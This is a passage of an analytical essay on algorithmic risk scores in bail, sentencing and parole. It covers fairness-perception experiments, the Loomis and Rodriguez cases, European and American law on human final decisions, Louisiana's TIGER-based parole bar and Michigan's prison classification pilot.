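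Chen and colleagues tested the factual claim in two experiments with samples chosen to resemble the US population. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith, all ending with a decision against him. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another, he asked for bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he was awaiting sentence for manslaughter because a teller had died of a heart attack while John was robbing a bank.

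The stories differed in who decided, whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could understand the decision. The researchers described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. When the algorithm decided and John had a hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Understandable decisions used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each fact had mattered. The second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

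| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People thought the algorithm was less fair, by about half a point. They also valued a hearing before a machine, and the larger experiment found no clear sign that they valued it less than one before a person. The effect of a hearing is probably somewhat larger than measured, because about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had had one.

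In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and an understandable decision add up to 0.58, the same as the loss from using an algorithm. An algorithm that offered both was therefore rated about as fair as a human who offered neither, though a human who offered both was still rated much fairer. Chen and colleagues call making up the loss in this way "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if the algorithm gives people something that the human it replaces did not. An algorithm could do that if it replaced a parole board that never meets prisoners, but it would have much less to add in a sentencing court, where offenders already get a hearing.

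The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. That is the order we would expect if people mind an algorithm more when the decision is a moral one, but chance could explain the differences. Chen and colleagues treat the lack of a clear difference as a sign that human judges have no special advantage in sentencing. The test was too weak to show that, since the gap for sentencing could plausibly be more than half a point larger than the gap for the refund.

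The researchers also estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the feeling that the decision-maker understood John for 12%, and his chance to have his say for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, over half of the gap comes from doubts about the quality of the decision, and better evidence might remove those doubts. The four beliefs leave nearly a third of the gap unexplained, and some of that may be a plain preference for being judged by a person.

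### A human who barely looks

Real courts almost always combine a score with a person. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. A human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority decided a sentence, a bail application or an arbitration. According to a seminar notice of the same title in NJB, a Dutch law journal, the design also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

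The mixed procedure closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservatives, even when the human did very little, but only partly for black liberals. A smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), also found that participants rated mixed decisions much like human ones, although a sample of that size could miss a modest difference.

If a brief glance satisfies people as well as a careful review does, their approval is little evidence that the review protects anyone. These results therefore support giving a person the final say less than they first appear to. Chen and colleagues worry about "human-washing", in which a court uses nominal oversight to make a flawed algorithm acceptable. Participants in their experiments would probably have approved of the Nevada plan.

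All of these participants read about somebody else's case, and none of the studies measured whether people obeyed a decision. Someone who has just spent 83 days in jail might care more about the outcome, or might care a great deal about having had the chance to speak. The first two experiments also took place before most Americans had used a chatbot, so the gap may have grown or shrunk since then. The two 2026 studies show that it hasn't disappeared.

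### Huq's and Sunstein's doubts

Huq considered several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation, reasons and individual treatment, and concluded that none supports a general right. He also pointed out that judges' discretion has itself done serious harm. He instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Under such a right, if a tool estimated a 40% risk of arrest for a group of defendants and only 25% of them were later arrested, a defendant in that group could challenge the tool.

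The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion. He finds that the right has secured neither accurate decisions nor individual dignity, and he wants other legal mechanisms to support human agency.

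Huq's proposal would help against outdated formulas, which no single hearing can expose, but it would not help a prisoner whose file is wrong or settle how much risk justifies detention. Huq was also writing about government decisions in general, from welfare to bail, so someone could agree that there is no general right to a human decision and still think sentencing needs a person who can show mercy.

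Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, argues for algorithms in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) on grounds of both accuracy and fairness. He argues that an algorithm prevents unequal treatment because it doesn't give two similar people different results. A prisoner who spends an extra year inside because he was assigned a harsher panel has been wronged too, and defenders of human judgment tend to say little about him. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can repeat past discrimination, but he thinks careful design can deal with much of this.

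The claim that algorithms are free of noise is most defensible when the algorithm is a points table. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* criticises the book for extending it to machine learning, where the computer derives its rules from examples. Different examples could produce different rules, and so different scores for the same prisoner. Sunstein's argument is also weaker if judges can overrule the score, because they may do so inconsistently.

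### Which arguments need a human final say

The table sorts the arguments by the least that would satisfy them.

| Argument | Does it need a human final say? | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Desert and the risk threshold | No | Values that officials set openly in advance |
| Mercy | Yes, but only towards leniency | Someone free to reduce a sentence or grant release |
| Change since the offence | Mostly not | Inputs that a prisoner can improve |
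| Individual treatment | No | Relevant inputs and a chance to add evidence |
| Role-reversibility | Yes, for those who accept it | A judge or jury who could be judged in turn |
| Being heard | No | A listener who can change the record |
| Reasons | No | A published formula and a defence of its consequences |
| Responsibility | No | An official who can change or suspend the formula |
| Legitimacy | Not necessarily | A hearing and an understandable decision, where people now get neither |

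Most of the arguments that don't require a human to have the final say still require a way to challenge the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to do so, modelled on due process, alongside rules that govern AI systems as a whole. Under such a right, the official who hears a challenge has the final say only if they may reject the score, and only in the cases that people contest. If they may only correct the facts and recalculate, the formula still determines the result.

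The cases people contest may not be the ones with the most mistakes. Alexander needed a fellow prisoner to read ProPublica's questions to him and write down his answers, and he would need at least as much help to contest a score.

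## Who has the final say in law

Courts and legislatures have mostly adopted the rule that an official may consider a risk score but must make the decision. Officials can often formally comply with little effort. Louisiana departed from this rule in August 2024, when it began refusing parole hearings to prisoners because of their scores.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, all of them high, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because their maker kept the method secret, and that using scores that described a group violated his right to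 an individual sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the determining factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score. Each presentence report with a COMPAS score must also include a warning to the judge about the tool's secrecy, its use of group data and doubts about how it treats minority offenders.

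These limits are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use scores to pick out low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison, which is a decision about whether to imprison someone. The requirement that judges give other reasons for a sentence is also weak, because nobody could check the Loomis judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

### European and British rules

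Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but a person can usually still ask for a human to step in. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police, prosecutors and prisons.

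A bank can easily claim that its decisions aren't automated if an employee approves each one. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar claim in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the loan decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

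The GDPR doesn't govern criminal cases, but the court's test is useful for them. Under that test, a recommendation that judges almost always follow would count as the decision, even if a judge signs the order, while one that judges reject in 30% of cases, as in Dane County, probably would not.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, along with some tools that law-enforcement bodies use to predict reoffending. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. Developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and reject the output. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

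These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, that a person will commit a crime. The Act may not cover a simple points table, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. If so, the oversight duties would not apply to many of the scores that courts use.

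Britain kept the GDPR's rule on automated decisions when it left the EU, but loosened it in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act lets organisations fully automate important decisions in most cases if they tell the people affected, let them object and offer human review on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also made similar changes for law-enforcement bodies. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature isn't enough to take a decision outside these rules.

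### New laws in American states

Virginia seems to have the most direct American law on the subject. Since July 2025, the judge or other responsible official there must make every decision about bail, sentencing, probation and parole, though they may use a recommendation from an AI tool. Defendants can challenge the recommendation in any way the law already allows. Montana passed a law the same year that requires human review of some government decisions made with AI, but it isn't specifically about criminal justice.

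Virginia's law requires a human decision-maker to be involved but does not specify how much that person must do. A parole official who read only the score and agreed with it would arguably comply.

### When involvement is real

European data-protection regulators proposed a stricter standard in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. To meet this standard, the person would also need enough time to consider the data in each case.

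The mid-Atlantic bail judges had the power to reject the score but usually spent less than five minutes on a hearing. The Nevada benefits referees would have had about the same amount of time. Loomis's judge had more time but didn't know how COMPAS weighed its inputs, so he could not tell whether he was double-counting a fact already included in the score.

Competence is the hardest requirement to check, and a judge who lacks it can make decisions worse even with plenty of time, full information and complete freedom. An inspector can time the hearings, list what the judge sees and read the rules on overrides. But finding out whether a judge's overrides are any good takes data on what defendants later did, and in the mid-Atlantic study most weren't.

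A legal right to reject a recommendation can also be hard to use in practice. Kentucky's judges and Nevada's referees both had this right, but the judges could use it with a couple of words over the phone, while a referee who used it would have triggered an investigation.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that most of them assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that such policies make matters worse by making poor tools seem legitimate, since an agency can answer any doubt about a tool by pointing to the person overseeing it.

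*Loomis* fits the second argument well. The court knew of doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and its treatment of minorities, and it told judges to be careful. It didn't require evidence that the tool worked in Wisconsin before judges saw more of its scores. Green's first argument is somewhat too pessimistic, since a minority of the mid-Atlantic judges did improve on the formula, but a policy for all judges can't rely on what a minority of them can do.

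Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as the agency proposes, and the public would then have a say. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. Public input is less of a safeguard, because Louisiana's legislature approved its parole rule openly and through the normal process.

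### A court that would not look inside the decision

A prisoner who thinks his risk score is wrong can ask a court to review the parole board's decision. Mr Rodriguez, who had spent decades in prison in Massachusetts for a crime he committed at 16, did so. The board had repeatedly refused him parole, relying on a tool that rated him a high risk. He argued that the board had not properly considered facts that lower the risk, such as his age and good behaviour.

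The board would not reveal whether the tool accounted for those facts or whether anyone had tested it on people imprisoned when young. In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the state's highest court held that it could review whether the board had considered certain factors, but not how it had considered them, so it never decided whether using the tool was constitutional. This account comes from EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022). EPIC, a privacy group, was not neutral, since it had filed a brief asking the court to require testing and disclosure.

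The board's final say protected the score in this case. Because the members could give the score any weight they liked, the court treated that weight as part of their discretion and did not interfere with it. If a law had made the score binding, Rodriguez's lawyers would at least have had a fixed rule to challenge.

### What TIGER was for

Louisiana has such a law. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke of Louisiana State University (LSU) developed the state's TIGER score with its corrections department, using 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the tool is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced.

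LSU reports that 42% to 47% of parolees returned to prison within five years, so a rule predicting that nobody would return would have been right more than half the time. The old form was barely more accurate. If the 80% refers to the same outcome, TIGER was a real improvement, but it would still be wrong about one person in five.

Nordyke told ProPublica that the aim was to flood the highest-risk prisoners with services, but the score also affected parole from early on. In 2016, before the state adopted the tool, a low score calculated specially for Andrew Hundley helped him win release after 19 years. A court had sentenced him to life at 15. Law students at LSU later used low scores to argue for other prisoners' release. According to Shihadeh, the old form had rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk, so almost nobody got out.

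The tool's creators expected it to influence parole, mainly by identifying people who were safe to release. A low score can be good evidence for release even if a moderate score is not strong enough evidence to refuse a hearing.

Before 2024, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating, while others treated the score as one factor among several. The chance of parole for a prisoner with a moderate rating therefore depended partly on which members he faced. The new law removed this inconsistency by requiring all members to follow the strictest members' practice.

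### The 2024 law

The Louisiana Legislature made several changes, all effective 1 August 2024. Besides a low-risk rating, three years without serious misconduct and a unanimous vote, a prisoner now needs 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, treatment for any drug problem, and a course or certificate in education or job skills.

The low-risk condition seems to predate the 2024 law, since the Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 5* only gives the clause a new letter. It seems to have been one of the conditions for granting parole by majority vote. A prisoner who didn't meet it could still go free if the panel was unanimous, as Alonzo Allen's was in 2021. The 2024 law made the condition a requirement for all parole.

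The law requires a low rating for parole to be *granted*, which would allow the board to hold a hearing first. In practice, the corrections department checks the rating beforehand, and only prisoners with a low rating get a hearing date. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes this as keeping hearings to cases that are "appropriate for review under current law". As a result, a prisoner with a moderate rating has no chance to tell the board that the rating is wrong.

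The inputs make this worse, because most of them describe a prisoner's past and can't change. Calvin Alexander had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. He had since learned a trade, taken anger management classes and entered drug treatment, but none of this could lower his rating.

Allen's record was no better than Alexander's. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, while Alexander was serving 20 years for drug offences. Allen had twice had his parole revoked, and prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. He got out because a warden could describe his progress to people with the power to act on it. Alexander might have been refused even with a hearing, as about half of the prisoners who had one in the two years before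 2024 were. But if he was a typical applicant, he lost a roughly even chance of release, and in April 2025 he still had five years to serve.

Federal prisons come closest to Louisiana's rule. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn credits towards early release by completing programmes, and the score from a tool called PATTERN largely determines who can use them. A lawyer told Michigan Public (2022) that the tool in effect separates federal prisoners who can get out early this way from those who can't. But PATTERN counts completed programmes and conduct in prison, so a prisoner can lower his score, and a warden can approve an exception for someone whose score is too high.

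### How much of the fall in parole came from the score

Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect. In January 2026, ProPublica published figures for the two years before and after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
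| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

Paroles fell to 185 because there were fewer hearings and the board became stricter. If only the number of hearings had fallen, 714 hearings at the old rate would have led to about 343 paroles. If only the board had become stricter, 1,785 hearings at the new rate would have led to about 463.

The score can explain only part of the first change, and the timing suggests that part was fairly small. The board reported 71 paroles in 2024. At the corrections department's figure of six a month, about 30 of them would have come between August and December, leaving about 41 for the seven months before the law took effect, which is also about six a month. (The department may count paroles slightly differently from the board.) So parole had apparently collapsed before TIGER could bar anyone. Hearings rose from 343 in 2024 to 391 in 2025, the first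 full year of the new rule.

Landry's new board members are the most likely cause of the early fall in paroles. The board attributes the fall to harder cases, reporting that the share of prisoners convicted of violent crimes rose from about 43% in 2012 to over 55% in 2025. A 2017 law had also made many nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole, and most of them had already left. But these changes were gradual and can't easily explain a fall from 32 paroles a month to about six within a year.

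The state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month, and this count is a better guide to the score's own effect. If half of those prisoners would have won parole, the rate before 2024, the rule prevented about eight releases a month. At the new board's rate, it prevented about four. Both estimates are rough. They may be too high because prisoners with moderate ratings may do worse than average at hearings, or too low because the count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date.

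The effect may still grow, because some of the roughly 13,000 prisoners with moderate or high ratings will only reach their parole dates in later years. But most people who commit offences on or after 1 August 2024 won't join this group, because they can't get parole, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024). The few exceptions are mainly for people who were under 18 at the time of the offence.

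Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, defended it as a way to clear out hopeless applications so that the board could get to deserving prisoners sooner. The board's figures don't support this argument, since the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

### Refusal by score, release by vote

A low rating only gets a prisoner a hearing. Tyrone Charles went to prison for armed robbery at about 20 and appeared before a three-member panel in July 2025, aged 53. He presumably had a low rating, since he was given a hearing. A charity had offered him housing and work, and two members voted to release him. The third, Steve Prator, voted against release, which kept Charles in prison. Prator had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery.

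The votes also allow a comparison between members of the same board, which research on parole has mostly lacked. Louisiana assigns its members to cases at random. Prator and Carolyn Stapleton, who worked in victim services, have voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, has done so nearly twice as often. The raw rates don't account for chance, but because cases are assigned at random, a gap that size is decent evidence of level noise.

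The gap matters more because panels must be unanimous. If all seven members sit equally often, 71% of three-member panels include Prator, Stapleton or both. Such a panel can't parole more than about 21% of its prisoners on average, however lenient the other members are. A prisoner who gets one of the other panels may have much better odds. The score has made refusals consistent for people with moderate ratings, but the result for those who pass it still depends on which panel they get.

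Even after a unanimous vote, the 2024 law lets the board withdraw parole for any reason it thinks appropriate until the prisoner signs the certificate and leaves custody.

In Louisiana, a moderate or high risk rating bars people from parole, even if they have done well. Many still leave prison early, because another law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The parole board doesn't choose who is released this way, but it has recently begun to review some of the people whose scores had barred them from parole, so that it can set conditions for their supervision.

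Supporters of parole point out that 22.2% of people released by the board returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences. Most of that gap may exist because the board picked safer people. A fairer test of the TIGER rule would look at prisoners whom the board paroled between 2018 and 2024 despite moderate ratings. If few of them came back, the rule is keeping the wrong people in prison. The state must have most of the data, because it knows whom it released and who returned, but it doesn't seem to have published the answer.

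### Challenges and an exception

The strongest legal objection to Louisiana's rule is that it applies to people already in prison. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. The law professor Sonja Starr told ProPublica that the rule appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners can't lower their scores.

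Courts have been reluctant to accept this argument for parole. *Wrong Turn Ex Post Facto Clause* (Reingold and Thomas, 2018) contrasts this reluctance with sentencing, where courts routinely strike down retroactive increases. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a parole board hold hearings less often, because the law created only a speculative risk of longer imprisonment.

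The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas has reached different conclusions about changes to parole and commutation rules. Clarke reports in *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto* that in 2013 the court upheld changes that let Louisiana's pardon board deny hearings on commutation (a reduction of the sentence) and made prisoners wait longer to reapply. In a Texas case, which Clarke describes in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, the court held that a new voting rule might be unconstitutional for prisoners whose crimes predated it. The rule required two-thirds of the whole parole board to agree, where a simple majority of a panel had been enough.

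Louisiana's bar seems easier to challenge than the law in *Morales*. California's board could still hold an earlier hearing if a case deserved one, while Louisiana's board cannot hear a prisoner with a moderate rating. Allen's release also shows that prisoners with that rating had a real chance of parole before. The state can reply that parole was never guaranteed and that the older statute already used the same rating. No court seems to have ruled on the TIGER rule yet.

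The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) has since made an exception to it, opening parole to certain immigrants "notwithstanding any other provision of law" so that the federal government can deport them. The prisoner must have a removal order or an immigration detainer, and must not be serving a sentence for a sex offence or for a violent crime that carries ten years or more. Both the governor and the local district attorney must approve the hearing. The act doesn't require a low TIGER rating. By August 2025 a special panel was holding brief video hearings for these cases, according to ProPublica and Verite News' *Louisiana Virtually Eliminated Parole. Now It’s Releasing Prisoners to Deport Them*.

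The exception has some logic, because a deported person is less likely to reoffend in Louisiana. But two prisoners with the same record and the same moderate rating now get different treatment because one is deportable. The exception also shows that the legislature doesn't regard the score as an absolute reason to keep someone in prison.

The same 2025 law tightened the rules for most other prisoners. Several groups that had needed only one clean year, including some prisoners over 60, now need three. Alexander's main remaining option may be commutation, which requires four favourable votes from the pardon board and the governor's approval. The board expects more commutation applications as parole becomes harder to get.

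### Security levels in Michigan

From 1 December 2026, selected men's prisons in Michigan will use a new algorithm to help place people in one of four general-population security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. These placements get less attention than parole decisions. The state's corrections department developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's statement, which describes the pilot as a test before any wider use.

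The department expects the tool to improve its predictions of future violence by "approximately 30%", which could mean quite different things. If the present system has an AUC of 0.60, a 30% higher AUC would be 0.78, which is very good for this kind of prediction. But if the 30% applies only to the system's margin over a coin toss, which has an AUC of 0.50, the new AUC would be only 0.63.

Unlike Louisiana's TIGER score, the Michigan tool will use continuously updated information, so a prisoner's recent conduct should be able to change his classification. The department's director, Heidi Washington, said that placement should fit people's "current behaviors and needs". Counting recent conduct would address one of the main complaints about TIGER, provided that prisoners can see which conduct counted and correct mistakes, though constant updates also give them more entries to check.

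Prisoners at higher security levels move around less and may have fewer choices of vocational training and higher education. A prisoner whom the tool wrongly places at Level V could therefore have less to show the board at his parole hearing. The mistake would also be hard to detect. If he commits no violence there, he may never have been dangerous, or close supervision may have stopped him. This is a version of the selective labels problem.

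The department did not say in its announcement whether staff may override the tool. The Michigan Department of Corrections' rule in the *Michigan Administrative Code*, as it stood in September 2024, describes a security classification as a determination "based on the experience of correctional administrators" and provides for a security classification committee. If that rule still applies, the tool can only advise the staff who classify prisoners. The pilot could then show how often staff and the tool disagree and which turns out to be right, but only if staff record their own judgment before they see the tool's output.
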